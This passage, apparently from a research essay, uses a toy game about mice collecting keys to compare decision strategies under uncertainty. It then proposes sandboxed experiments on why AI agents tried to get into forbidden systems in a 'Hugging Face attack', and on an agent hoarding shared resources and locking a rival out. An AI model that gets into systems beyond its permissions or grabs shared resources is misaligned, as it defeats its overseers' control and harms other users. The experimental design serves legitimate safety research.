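| 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A mouse that can see the chests in the corridor gathers either one key or five, three on average. When the chests are hidden, a mouse that maximises expected reward always gathers five, one that minimises its largest regret gathers four, and a maximin mouse gathers only one. Hiding the chests therefore leads the expected-reward and regret-minimising mice to gather more keys on average, and the maximin mouse to gather fewer.

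The choice of strategy also depends on the odds. If long corridors turn up less than 30% of the time, the mouse that maximises expected reward gathers one key, while the one that minimises regret still gathers four. Researchers would therefore need at least three versions of the game, one with the chests in view, one with the chests hidden and the odds stated, and one with the chests hidden and the odds unstated. Comparing the first two would show the effect of ordinary risk, and comparing the last two would show the effect of not knowing the odds. A written version of the problem would work for a language model.

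Adding a second mouse that needs keys from the same supply would show whether the first mouse's extra keys leave the other with too few. With six keys in the maze, a mouse that takes five leaves only one. The researchers could then let the first mouse lock the other out and see whether it does so more often when it can't see the corridor.

A similar design would distinguish between the explanations of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers could put agents in a sealed environment, give half of them solvable tasks and half impossible ones, and tell half of each group exactly how the scoring works. If agents with solvable tasks tried to get into forbidden systems more often when they didn't know how the scoring worked, uncertainty would be a cause in its own right. If only the agents with impossible tasks tried to get in, whether or not they knew how the scoring worked, the impossible tasks would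 be the cause.
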